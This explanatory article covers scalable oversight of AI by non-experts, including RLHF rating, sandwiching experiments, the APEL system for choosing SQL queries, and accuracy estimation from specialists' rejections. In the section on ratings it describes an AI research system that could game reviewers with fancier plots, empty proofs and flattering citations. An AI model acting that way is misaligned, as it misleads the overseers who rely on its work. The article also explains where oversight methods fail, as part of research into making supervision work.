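# Indirect supervision of AI by non-experts who cannot check its outputs directly

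## Why people are asked to supervise work they cannot check

Indirect supervision is a way of judging an AI system's output by answering easier questions that bear on whether it is correct, without inspecting the output itself. It is meant for non-experts, people who lack the skill to produce or directly check the output. Who counts as a non-expert depends on the task, so a surgeon is usually one when the output is a database query. Researchers have developed the method furthest for computer programs and for descriptions of large text collections.

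SQL is the standard language for retrieving data from a database, which is a set of linked tables. Short queries are close to English. To find the age of the youngest person in department A, a programmer writes `SELECT MIN(Age) FROM People WHERE Department = 'A'`, which takes the People table, keeps the rows for department A and returns the smallest age. Longer queries quickly stop resembling English. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives two candidate queries for the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". Each query links three tables (students, pets, and a list of who owns which pet) once for cats and once for dogs, then keeps the overlap. Both run without error, and on many databases they return the same names.

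One of the two queries is wrong because it looks for the overlap among first names instead of among students. Someone who has never written SQL cannot tell which one by reading them, and Zhong and colleagues think even expert programmers would find it hard. In the lecture slides *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, Zhong marks one of the two as an expert's work, but that does not show which query is correct, because experts also make subtle mistakes in queries like these.

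### What a rating measures

The difficulty of checking AI outputs matters because companies use human judgement to build these systems. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers collect its answers to many requests, pay people to score or rank them, and adjust the model so that answers like the highly rated ones become more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

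A rater's score reflects how good an answer looks to the rater. In Zhong's example, a language model writes a poem about a neural network design, the rater gives it ten out of ten because "it appears to be good", and training then pushes the model towards whatever raises the rating. The gap between appearing good and being good is small, perhaps nonexistent, for a short poem, but much wider for a scientific paper. Zhong warns that a research system trained on reviewers' ratings could gain points with fancier plots, proofs that add nothing and flattering citations of the reviewers' own work, while a real assessment would require going through the code and repeating the experiment. A rater who knows no SQL can judge the two pet queries only by surface features, such as their length or whether they run, so the score gives almost no information about which query is right.

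As models improve, people are asked to supervise more work that they cannot check. In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a graph with two lines. The difficulty of the tasks AI systems take on rises as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross.

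### Four reasons why a person cannot check

People fail to check an output for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Missing skill is the plainest. Someone without SQL could stare at the pet queries all afternoon and be no wiser.

Other people have the skill to check the work but too little time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, created this condition deliberately by giving participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which they could understand but which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Professional programmers now face the same time pressure at work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed some 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. After firms adopted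 AI agents, their programmers produced code faster, but reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision, so part of the gain did not reach the finished software.

People also cannot check work when there is too much material to read. Suppose an airline has 100,000 customer reviews, and an AI system reports that complaints about legroom have become more common since last year. Anyone who reads English can tell whether a single review mentions legroom. But reading all of them at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work, and the reader would have to keep a reliable count throughout. The line between this problem and a shortage of time is blurry, but ten more minutes, which would help the reader of the short story a lot, would make no difference to the airline.

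Finally, there may be no known answer to check against. The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A gold standard is the set of answers that a study treats as correct when it scores people and systems, and it can contain errors. The pet example comes from research on Spider, a public collection of English questions that experts paired with SQL queries. Many researchers have used those queries as a gold standard. Zhong and colleagues carefully reviewed 240 of them and corrected 61. Anyone who had scored a system against the uncorrected set would have risked marking right answers wrong. The corrected set is surely closer to the ground truth, but it is still a gold standard made by people and may contain errors. Some requests also have no single correct answer until somebody clarifies them. For example, if a database contains two Kyles, "Count the number of friends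 Kyle has" could refer to either one.

Non-experts struggle to check programs mainly because they lack the skill. As the software grows, they also run short of time, and so do experts. When a system lists the differences between two collections of text, its output is hard to check mainly because there is so much to read. There is also no known answer to compare it with, because nobody has listed the true differences beforehand. Checking takes little special skill, at least when the texts are ordinary ones like airline reviews.

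### How common the problem has become

In 2022 this was largely a problem for researchers preparing for later systems, but it has since become an everyday one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. In May 2026 the strongest models reached the end of the scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its present tasks, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for the company's Claude Mythos Preview. However, METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score automatically, and METR found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.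 Much of the work that people give to AI has no automatic scorer.

AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic put its own share at more than 80% in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Approval gets harder as the volume grows. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Wang's team builds Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a separate repository, where Claude writes about 90% of the code and machines do most of the reading. The team also says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic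 Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

By the team's figures, this has gone well so far. Between June and September, merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. These figures are real evidence, but the team reverses a change only after someone or something notices a fault. Engineers elsewhere are less comfortable. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

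Unlike the people described so far, a growing number of users cannot read code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the phrase "vibe coding" in February 2025, and it at first meant accepting AI-written code with limited inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recounts how the term has since broadened to cover building software by describing it in ordinary language, which non-programmers also do. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported in June that non-developers were the fastest-growing group of users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what workers in business functions did with Codex.

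It is hard to tell whether these users get working software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, many of them outside software jobs. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, so they mostly chose what to build and let the agent decide how. People in other occupations reached "verified success" in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs, which is a small gap. But a model assigned those verdicts by reading transcripts, and it could count the user's own statement that the work was good as evidence. That statement is weak evidence when the user cannot read code, for the same reason that the rater's ten out of ten was.

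In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups held similar opinions of the code's quality and knew of its limitations. But the only people who reported never checking AI code before using it were non-developers, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked it. These habits are self-reported, but they fit the earlier studies that Fawzy and colleagues review, in which untrained users often assumed that a program was correct if it ran.

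### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Indirect supervision is one approach to what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even as they become better than their supervisors at the task.

To test whether any such approach helps people judge better, researchers need the right answers, but these approaches are meant for tasks where people do not have them. Leike wants test tasks that come from the real world, are too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known ground truth, but points out that tasks with the first two properties usually lack the third.

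Sandwiching is a way around this, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design. The researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts. The non-experts use the model to get the best answers they can, with no help from the experts, even in writing. The experts only score the result at the end. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people with no medical training must get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. Zhong's slides add that, to pass, the non-expert working with the AI must score higher than both the non-expert alone and the AI alone. Leike cautions that the design still depends on having trustworthy experts. It can therefore show that a method works below the level of the best humans, but whether the method would still work above that level has to be inferred.

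Indirect supervision resembles several other approaches to scalable oversight. It asks people for simple observations, such as whether one review mentions legroom, whereas debate asks a human judge to read AI systems' arguments for opposing answers and pick a winner. In AI critique, a model points out possible flaws, and the person still has to look at the output to check whether each is real. Researchers who train a strong model on weak labels accept that the labels contain errors and hope the model will do better than its teacher, while indirect supervision tries to get better labels. Task decomposition splits up the work itself, as when a model summarises a book by first summarising its paragraphs and chapters so that people can check each piece, but indirect supervision leaves the work whole and changes only the question the person answers.

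## Replacing a hard judgement with an easier one

Sandwiching lets researchers measure whether non-experts have become better judges of AI work, but they still need a way to improve the non-experts' judgement. Zhong describes a method called Propose and Reduce. A model proposes several candidate outputs. The designers then replace the hard check, whether a candidate is correct, with an easier one that gives evidence about the answer. Finally, they set up the easier check so that a little human effort yields a lot of information.

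Zhong illustrates the recipe with a request for the age of the youngest person in department A. A language model writes several candidate SQL queries, but the non-expert sees only the request and a table of three people: Alice (26) and Bob (23) in department A, and Cathy (28) in department B. The non-expert can see that the answer is 23, and so can rule out a query that returns 28 without knowing any SQL. A table of a thousand rows could support the same check, but searching it by hand would be tedious, so the designers look for small tables on which the candidates still give different results.

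The person here judges only the number the query returns. People can also judge other facts related to an output, but at least one possible answer to the easier question must be more likely when the output is right than when it is wrong. "Is 23 the right age for this table?" meets that condition, while "does the query look professional?" is just as easy to answer but barely meets it.

Zhong's "victory condition" requires the choice made after the easier check to be correct more often than the model's own first choice. This is the half of the sandwiching test that compares the result with the AI alone, and it gets harder to meet as models improve. Suppose there are two candidates, the model's favourite is right 90% of the time, and a person answering an easier question is right 72% of the time. Following the person would cut accuracy from 90% to 72%. It is better to weigh the two. The model's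 favourite starts with odds of 9 to 1, and one contrary answer divides those odds by 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, which leaves the favourite ahead at 3.5 to 1. Three people would have to disagree independently with the model before switching made sense. If the model were right only 60% of the time, one person would be enough.

### Four premises

The case for the recipe rests on four premises:

1. At least one of the proposed candidates is correct.
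2. Answers to the easier questions distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones.
3. Non-experts answer the easier questions better than chance.
4. Their errors are independent enough to cancel out when several people answer.

Choosing carefully among candidates does not help when all of them are wrong. Zhong and colleagues discuss a database that lists orchestras, the year each was founded, and the company that records it. If a user asks which recording company is the oldest, the correct response is that the database lacks this information, because it gives founding years only for the orchestras. A model that can only propose queries cannot give that response. The candidate ceiling is the share of cases with at least one correct candidate, and choosing among candidates cannot raise accuracy above it. For the hardest class of requests in the study, the ceiling was 69%.

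The easier question can also fail to separate the candidates. If the table contains only Alice and Bob, the youngest person in department A is also the youngest person overall, so a query that ignores departments also returns 23. Even a correct answer from the person then doesn't show which query is right. Adding a 19-year-old in department B would fix this. But if two queries always return the same results and one of them takes an hour to run, no table would help someone choose between them.

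A passed check is stronger evidence the more often a wrong output would fail it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) formalise this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI says in reply. In their main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that would have to be true, such as one speaker's two sessions not overlapping, then draws items at random and compares them with the original records. If the list has 20 items and the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing it. The organiser would need 59 passed draws to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so it would be better to check all 20 items once.

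Random checks save work when each one is likely to expose any error. Zhang and colleagues mention Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two large grids of numbers without redoing the multiplication. The checker multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails each round at least half the time, so its chance of passing five rounds is at most 1 in 32. Human slips weaken the evidence from each pass, and over a long review they can also cause a true claim to be rejected. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and every slip leads to a rejection, a true claim passes all 20 checks only 67% of the time.

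People can understand an easy question and still get it wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Asking more people makes the majority more reliably wrong. When there are more than two options, the vote can go to a wrong one even if people choose the right one more often than chance. Zhong and colleagues showed people up to six outputs plus "none of the above", so with all seven choices a random guess is right about 14% of the time. If 30% of people picked the right output and 50% picked the same tempting wrong one, they would be right about twice as often as chance, but the wrong output would still win the vote.

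Extra people are more useful when their errors are more independent. Participants in Zhong and colleagues' study chose the right option 72% of the time. If errors at that rate were independent, a majority of five people would be right 86% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 99%. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret and never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and habits of reading. If everyone asked about Kyle's friends assumes the request means the first of the two Kyles in the table, 25 people provide no more information than one.

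Competence and independence also tend to fail on the same questions. The 72% is an average, and it could come from each person being right 87% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 12% of the time on a confusing remaining fifth. In that case, the majority's accuracy would approach 80% instead of 100% as the crowd grew, because the majority would get nearly all the confusing questions wrong. Something like this happened when Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, while the panel's majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive art is rare, and taking a majority vote meant counting that shared knowledge many times.

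Prelec and colleagues partly remedied this by also asking people to predict how others would answer, then choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted. Those who thought Philadelphia was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew better expected to be outnumbered, so "no" was more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions, this rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. It requires some respondents to have the right information, and nobody has it in the case of the two Kyles.

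### Borderline cases

Suppose a patient takes a drug that an AI system recommended and then notices whether their headache has gone. This is indirect supervision because the patient, who knows nothing about pharmacology, can easily tell whether the headache has gone, and relief is more likely if the recommendation was good. The supervision is weak because most headaches pass anyway, and the patient cannot tell how often a useless drug would have seemed to work. In a clinical trial, researchers ask many patients the same easy question and compare their answers with those of people on a placebo, which is far more informative. In both cases, asking only about headaches would miss slow damage to the liver.

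An easier judgement can stand in for a harder one only if its answer depends on whether the AI's output is right. If an AI-written report implies that refunds doubled in March, for example, a manager could check the refunds account. Reading an AI-written summary of the report and finding it sensible is also easier than judging the report, but the manager learns almost nothing about whether the report is right, since a system that reached the wrong conclusions can summarise them just as smoothly. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that when a person asks the AI to clarify something, the reply can guide later checks but adds no evidence.

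Having a crowd vote on whether a proof is correct does not make the judgement easier, because each voter still faces the original question. Voters who cannot follow the proof will probably rely on the same cues, such as the author's reputation. Splitting the proof into steps is task decomposition, which can also fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

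A better way to involve non-specialists is to have a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, verify every step. People then only have to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original theorem. That judgement is still necessary, because a flawless formal proof can prove the wrong statement.

### When a specialist can only rule an answer out

Some questions span so many fields that no one person can answer them, even though many people know something relevant. A cardiologist who is not an expert on the question as a whole may still be able to tell that a case is not heart disease, without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such rejections to estimate an AI system's accuracy when nobody can supply the full set of right answers.

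Their protocol needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no gives a "complementary label", which only rules out that option. The specialist never sees the AI system's answer.

The estimate comes from counting how often the system avoids the rejected options. Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and q the probability that its answer differs from the option the specialist rejected. When the system is right, which happens with probability A, it always avoids the rejected option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist had a 1 in K − 1 chance of rejecting that very one. The system therefore avoids the rejected option with probability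 (K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives:

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists reject one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the system chose the rejected option on 30 of them, or 10%. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A wrong answer had only a one in three chance of being the rejected option, so the real error rate must be about three times 10%, or 30%.

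The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, where n is the number of rejections. In the example, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 questions with known answers. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, which is nearly four times as many in the example. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it takes 71 times as many.

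The estimate depends on how the rejected option is chosen. Yin and colleagues assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be rejected, and picking specialists at random guarantees this as long as they answer correctly. Letting people choose which option to reject would make the estimate unreliable. For the same system with 70% accuracy, the formula would give 100% if people always rejected an absurd option that the system would never choose, because there would be no collisions. It would give 10% if they always rejected the most tempting wrong option and the system chose that one whenever it erred, because q would be 0.7. Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If a cardiologist wrongly rules out heart disease, a correct AI answer becomes a collision, which on a four-option test lowers the system's estimated accuracy as much as three wrong answers would.

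Yin and colleagues tried the estimator on four sets of test questions, using small OpenAI models. They averaged three runs, with 300 labels of each kind per run, or 120 for GPQA, a smaller set of hard science questions. The combined estimate adds a larger set of rejections to the ordinary labels and gives more weight to the less noisy source. Figures are percentages, with the typical within-run standard error in brackets.

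| Questions | Options | Accuracy on the full set | From ordinary labels | From as many rejections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA (science) | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 44.9 (2.4) |

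The estimates from rejections alone come surprisingly close, but with errors of up to nine points, that is partly luck. The combined estimate is steadier because it uses more labels. Rejections were clearly weaker when there were many options. On a set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, the estimate of the model's accuracy from rejections was 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. Enlarging that set from 496 reports to 3,269 cut the standard error to 5.9 points.

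Yin and colleagues generated the rejections by computer from answers they already had, without involving any cardiologists or industry analysts. The experiments therefore confirm the formula and show how noisy it is in practice, but they don't show how often real specialists would wrongly reject an option, or what happens when a disease belongs to two fields.

The method also differs from Propose and Reduce in that it estimates a system's accuracy over many questions and usually cannot determine whether a particular answer is right. This estimate can still guide the system's design. Yin and colleagues used rejections to steer ADAS and AFlow, two programs that have a language model write procedures for answering questions, score each procedure, and try to improve on the best. The resulting procedures beat a range of hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

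For that comparison, Yin and colleagues ran each search with both q and the corrected estimate as the score, and reported whichever did better. The correction raised ADAS's accuracy on medical abstracts from 61.6% to 67.8%, but lowered it on GPQA from 47.2% to 42.4%. They attribute the drop to the correction amplifying noise. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the formula stretches the differences between scores by the same factor as the noise. On the same questions and rejections, the procedure with the highest q also has the highest corrected score. Chance in the search, or the way these programs respond to the size of a score, seems a more likely cause.

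## How non-programmers can choose between programs by looking at outputs

Zhong and colleagues turned Propose and Reduce into a working system for SQL called APEL (Active Programming by Examples using a prior derived from a natural Language utterance). APEL assigns a probability to each query proposed for the user's request, then creates a small database on which the queries return different results. The person picks a result, and APEL raises the probability of the queries that returned it. If doubt remains, it repeats the process with another database, up to three times per person. With real non-programmers, this raised accuracy from the language model's 59% to 75%.

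### From one request to sixteen candidates

The queries came from Codex, an OpenAI language model for code. Zhong and colleagues gave it a description of the database's tables, a few example requests with their queries, and the new request. For each new request, they prompted Codex 200 times with varying examples and collected 20 queries each time, for a total of 4,000. They discarded queries that would not run, tried the rest on 1,000 random databases, and merged those that gave the same outputs on every one.

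Merging matters because people and models can write the same program in many ways. If ages are whole numbers, `Age > 25` and `Age >= 26` select the same people. Suppose 40% of the samples are correct, split evenly between those two versions, and 30% are copies of one wrong query. Counting identical texts would rank the wrong query first, by 30% to 20%, while grouping queries by behaviour would rank the correct one first, by 40% to 30%.

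Zhong and colleagues kept the 16 most frequent groups and used their relative frequencies as prior probabilities, the probabilities before anyone answers a question. This reasonably assumes that queries Codex writes more often are more likely to be right. Scored against Spider's original answers, the most frequent group was correct for 72% of requests, and at least one of the 16 was correct for 94%. Keeping 32 groups would have added only one percentage point.

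### What the person sees

An output-selection question shows the request, a small database, and up to six different outputs in random order, followed by "none of the above". Pointing at a value highlights every matching value on the screen, which makes it easier to follow a student's number from one table to another.

The two queries for students with both a cat and a dog show how much a tiny database can reveal. Zhong and colleagues use two students named Alice, one with a dog and one with a cat. Adding a third student with both animals gives each query something to return:

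| Student number | Name | Pets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice Jones | dog |
| 2 | Alice Smith | cat |
| 3 | Ben Lee | cat, dog |

The faulty query lists the first names of cat owners (Alice and Ben) and dog owners (Alice and Ben), then returns the names on both lists, Alice and Ben. The correct query compares student numbers, finds only number 3 on both lists, and returns Ben. Anyone who reads the table carefully can see that neither of the two students named Alice has both pets, so they can expose the mistake by choosing "Ben" without knowing what the mistake was.

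### Updating on an answer

The simplest way to use an answer is to eliminate every program that returned something else. Pasupat and Liang tried this in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016), a direct forerunner of APEL. Their programs answered questions about Wikipedia tables, such as where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred. Pasupat and Liang made fictitious versions of each table by redrawing the entries in its columns, then paid crowd workers to answer the same question on five of them.

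The workers' answers removed the correct group of programs in 9% of the examples. Some workers made mistakes, some tables contained impossible data (such as people who died before they were born), and some questions were ambiguous. Pasupat and Liang then allowed a program to disagree with the workers on one of the five tables. This reduced the share of examples with no programs left from 11.3% to 3%, but it also reduced the share of wrong programs eliminated from 92.1% to 78%.

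APEL avoids this trade-off by lowering a program's probability instead of eliminating it. Let p(s) be the probability of program s before the question, s(i) its output on database i, and r the person's response. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

p(s | r) = p(s) × p(r | s(i)) / Σ p(s′) × p(r | s′(i))

The sum is over all candidates s′. The term p(r | s(i)) is the probability that the person would respond r if s(i) were the right output, so it has to allow for human error. While collecting answers, Zhong and colleagues assumed that a person knows the answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random. With k options, the person then chooses the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3/k and each wrong one with probability 0.3/k.

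Take the request for the age of the youngest person in department A, and a table with Alice (26) and Bob (23) in department A and David (19) in department B. Suppose there are three candidates:

- the youngest person overall, with prior probability 0.5 and output 19;
- the youngest person in department A, with prior probability 0.3 and output 23;
- the oldest person in department A, with prior probability 0.2 and output 26.

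There are four options, including "none of the above", so the person chooses the right one with probability 0.775 and each wrong one with probability 0.075. If the person picks 23, the correct program gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.775 = 0.2325. The other two get 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375 and 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015. Dividing by the total of 0.285 raises the correct program's probability from 0.30 to about 0.82 and lowers that of the program the language model ranked highest from 0.50 to 0.13.

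APEL stops asking once a candidate's probability passes 0.9, so it would now present another database. If the three programs again give three different outputs and the person again picks the correct program's, that program's probability rises to about 0.98. The method can also recover from a mistake. If the person had carelessly picked 26 on the first table, the correct program's probability would have fallen to 0.10, but two right answers afterwards would bring it back to 0.93. Elimination would have permanently discarded the correct program after that first mistake.

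However, the calculation assumes that a person's errors on successive questions are independent, and often they are not. Someone who overlooks the words "department A" will pick 19 every time. Here, one such answer raises the wrong program's probability to 0.91, above the threshold, so APEL would not show that person another question. A misreading that matches the program the language model rated most likely is therefore especially hard to catch without asking other people.

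A response of "none of the above" also leaves the probabilities unchanged here, because all three candidates' outputs are on the screen and each candidate makes that response equally unlikely. The formula therefore treats a person who correctly sees that every candidate is wrong the same as one who clicked at random. Participants could write such objections in a comment box, but Zhong and colleagues did not use the comments in the update.

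### How much a question is worth

To compare possible databases, APEL needs a number for how much an answer is likely to help. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)

Entropy is zero when one program is certain and four bits when 16 programs are equally likely. For the three programs in the example, it is 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a database is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

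IG(i) = H(p) − Σ p(r) × H(p | r)

Here the sum covers the possible responses, and p(r) is the chance of each one, given the current probabilities of the programs and the chance of human error. For the table with Alice, Bob and David, the possibilities are:

| Response | Chance | Youngest overall | Youngest in A | Oldest in A | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.425 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
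| 23 | 0.285 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 26 | 0.215 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| None of the above | 0.075 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chance of each response, is 0.81 bits, so the expected gain is 1.49 − 0.81, or about 0.67 bits. If people never made mistakes, one answer would remove all the uncertainty and the gain would be the full 1.49 bits. A 30% chance of guessing therefore reduces the expected gain by more than half.

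The same figure comes out of a rearranged formula, which makes the reason clearer:

IG(i) = H(response) − average H(response | correct program)

The responses have a total entropy of 1.80 bits, but 1.13 bits would remain even if the correct program were known, because people sometimes guess. APEL therefore gains only 0.67 bits of information about which program is correct. With a good database, the responses vary because the programs return different outputs.

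Without David's row, two of the programs would return the same answer, 23, and the expected gain from the question would drop to 0.30 bits under the same error model. Adding that one row therefore more than doubles the expected gain.

Zhong and colleagues tested the criterion separately on regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. GPT-4 proposed the patterns, and a computer simulated a person who always knew whether a string should be accepted. GPT-4's most frequent pattern was right 64% of the time, and its top ten included a right one 77% of the time. After at most three questions chosen for information gain, accuracy reached 77%, the highest possible with those ten patterns. Zhong and colleagues also tried asking about strings that the most frequent pattern accepted, which amounts to asking whether that pattern is right. Accuracy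 then reached only 68%, and the strings averaged 11.6 characters, compared with 5.3 for those chosen for information gain.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the criterion. It picks the best next question without planning ahead, so it might pass over a question that looks second-best now but would set up a much better one later. It also treats every difference in behaviour as equally important. A query that goes wrong only when two people tie for youngest counts as just as wrong as one that ignores departments, although the user would probably mind the second error far more. They suggest choosing questions by how much each would reduce the expected loss from a wrong output, but did not build this.

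### Finding a small database

APEL looks for the database with the highest expected information gain. To keep the tables readable, it considers only databases with at most 30 records and prefers the smaller one in a tie. There are too many possible databases to try, so Zhong and colleagues use a shortcut they call "fuzz-then-drop".

"Fuzzing" tests software by generating large numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them reveals a fault. APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then removes a random 5% of the records and recalculates the information gain. If the gain has fallen, it tries a different random 5%, up to 20 times, and if every attempt loses information, it accepts the best of them. Getting from 1,000 records down to 30 takes about 70 rounds. APEL repeats the procedure three times, keeps the best small database, and deletes any tables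 and columns that no candidate mentions.

Fuzz-then-drop is not guaranteed to find the best possible result. The idea of dropping records comes from Miao and colleagues, whose 2019 method provably finds the smallest set of records on which two queries differ, but only for a restricted kind of SQL. Fuzz-then-drop gives up that guarantee to handle ordinary queries and more than two candidates at once. It is also slow. One database can take several minutes, so for the study with real people, Zhong and colleagues prepared databases in advance for the different ways each person might answer, which took about 100 hours of processor time for 240 requests.

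In a computer simulation, the annotator always gave the answer that matched Spider's original query. With up to three questions per request, APEL chose the right program 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Codex alone. With only one question, it was right 81% of the time on its own small databases and 86% on Spider's sample databases. So a small database carries less information, but the extra questions more than made up for this. Spider's sample databases held 33,295 records on average, while APEL's held ten in total across all the questions about a request.

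Small random databases can also be very strange. Early versions put the United States in Asia, or asked for the youngest person in a department with nobody in it. Zhong and colleagues made several repairs:

- They copied values from real sample databases and, where possible, started from existing records instead of inventing combinations.
- They added a decoy program that always returns an empty value, with a probability of 1/16. To tell the real candidates apart from the decoy, the search has to find databases on which they return something.
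- They added further decoys by deleting parts of the candidates, such as the instruction to take a maximum. This steers the search away from tables with one row, where "the oldest" is a confusing thing to ask for.
- They tried for at most 15 records before allowing 30.

APEL also prefers to keep the values in a column unique if they were unique in the sample database, because two people with the same name confuse readers. This preference rules out the example with two students named Alice. If every student has a different first name, comparing names is the same as comparing students, and no database will separate the two pet queries. APEL relaxes its preferences one at a time, but only until it finds a database that would provide some information. If other candidate queries remain, it can keep asking about those and never test students who share a name. The search is therefore somewhat biased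 against the unusual cases in which subtle mistakes show up.

Some inputs were still odd in other ways. In one case, APEL used a table with contradictory ages and birthdays to distinguish a query that sorts people by age from one that sorts them by birthday. The number of records is also only a rough guide to effort, since most people would need a calculator to average eight nine-digit numbers, even though that involves just eight records.

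### Estimating reliability without known answers

A fixed error rate of 30% is crude, because some people are more careful than others and some databases are harder to read. After collecting the answers, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with an estimate for each combination of annotator and database:

chance of guessing = σ(α + β + b)

Here α is high for a careless annotator, β is high for a confusing database, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They chose the values that made the observed responses as likely as possible. For the responses r₁, r₂ and so on to one request, that likelihood is

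Σ p(s) × p(r₁ | s(i₁)) × p(r₂ | s(i₂)) × …

where p(s) is Codex's prior and the sum covers all the candidate programs. The correct program does not appear separately in the formula, so nobody has to supply it.

One standard way to find these values is expectation-maximisation. It starts with rough error rates and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each program is correct for each request. It then marks the annotators, using those probabilities as a provisional answer key. If the program that returns 23 currently has a probability of 0.98, someone who chose 23 gets 0.98 of the credit for a correct answer, and someone who chose 19 gets only the small probability of the program that returned 19. The marks give better error rates, which give a better key, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

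Zhong and colleagues checked the estimates against the true answers, which the model had not been given. Given one correct and one incorrect response, the model rated the correct one more likely to be right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its average squared error was 0.185, compared with 0.20 for predicting the true overall rate of 72% for every response. This improvement is small, and most of the variation in who gets which question right remains unexplained.

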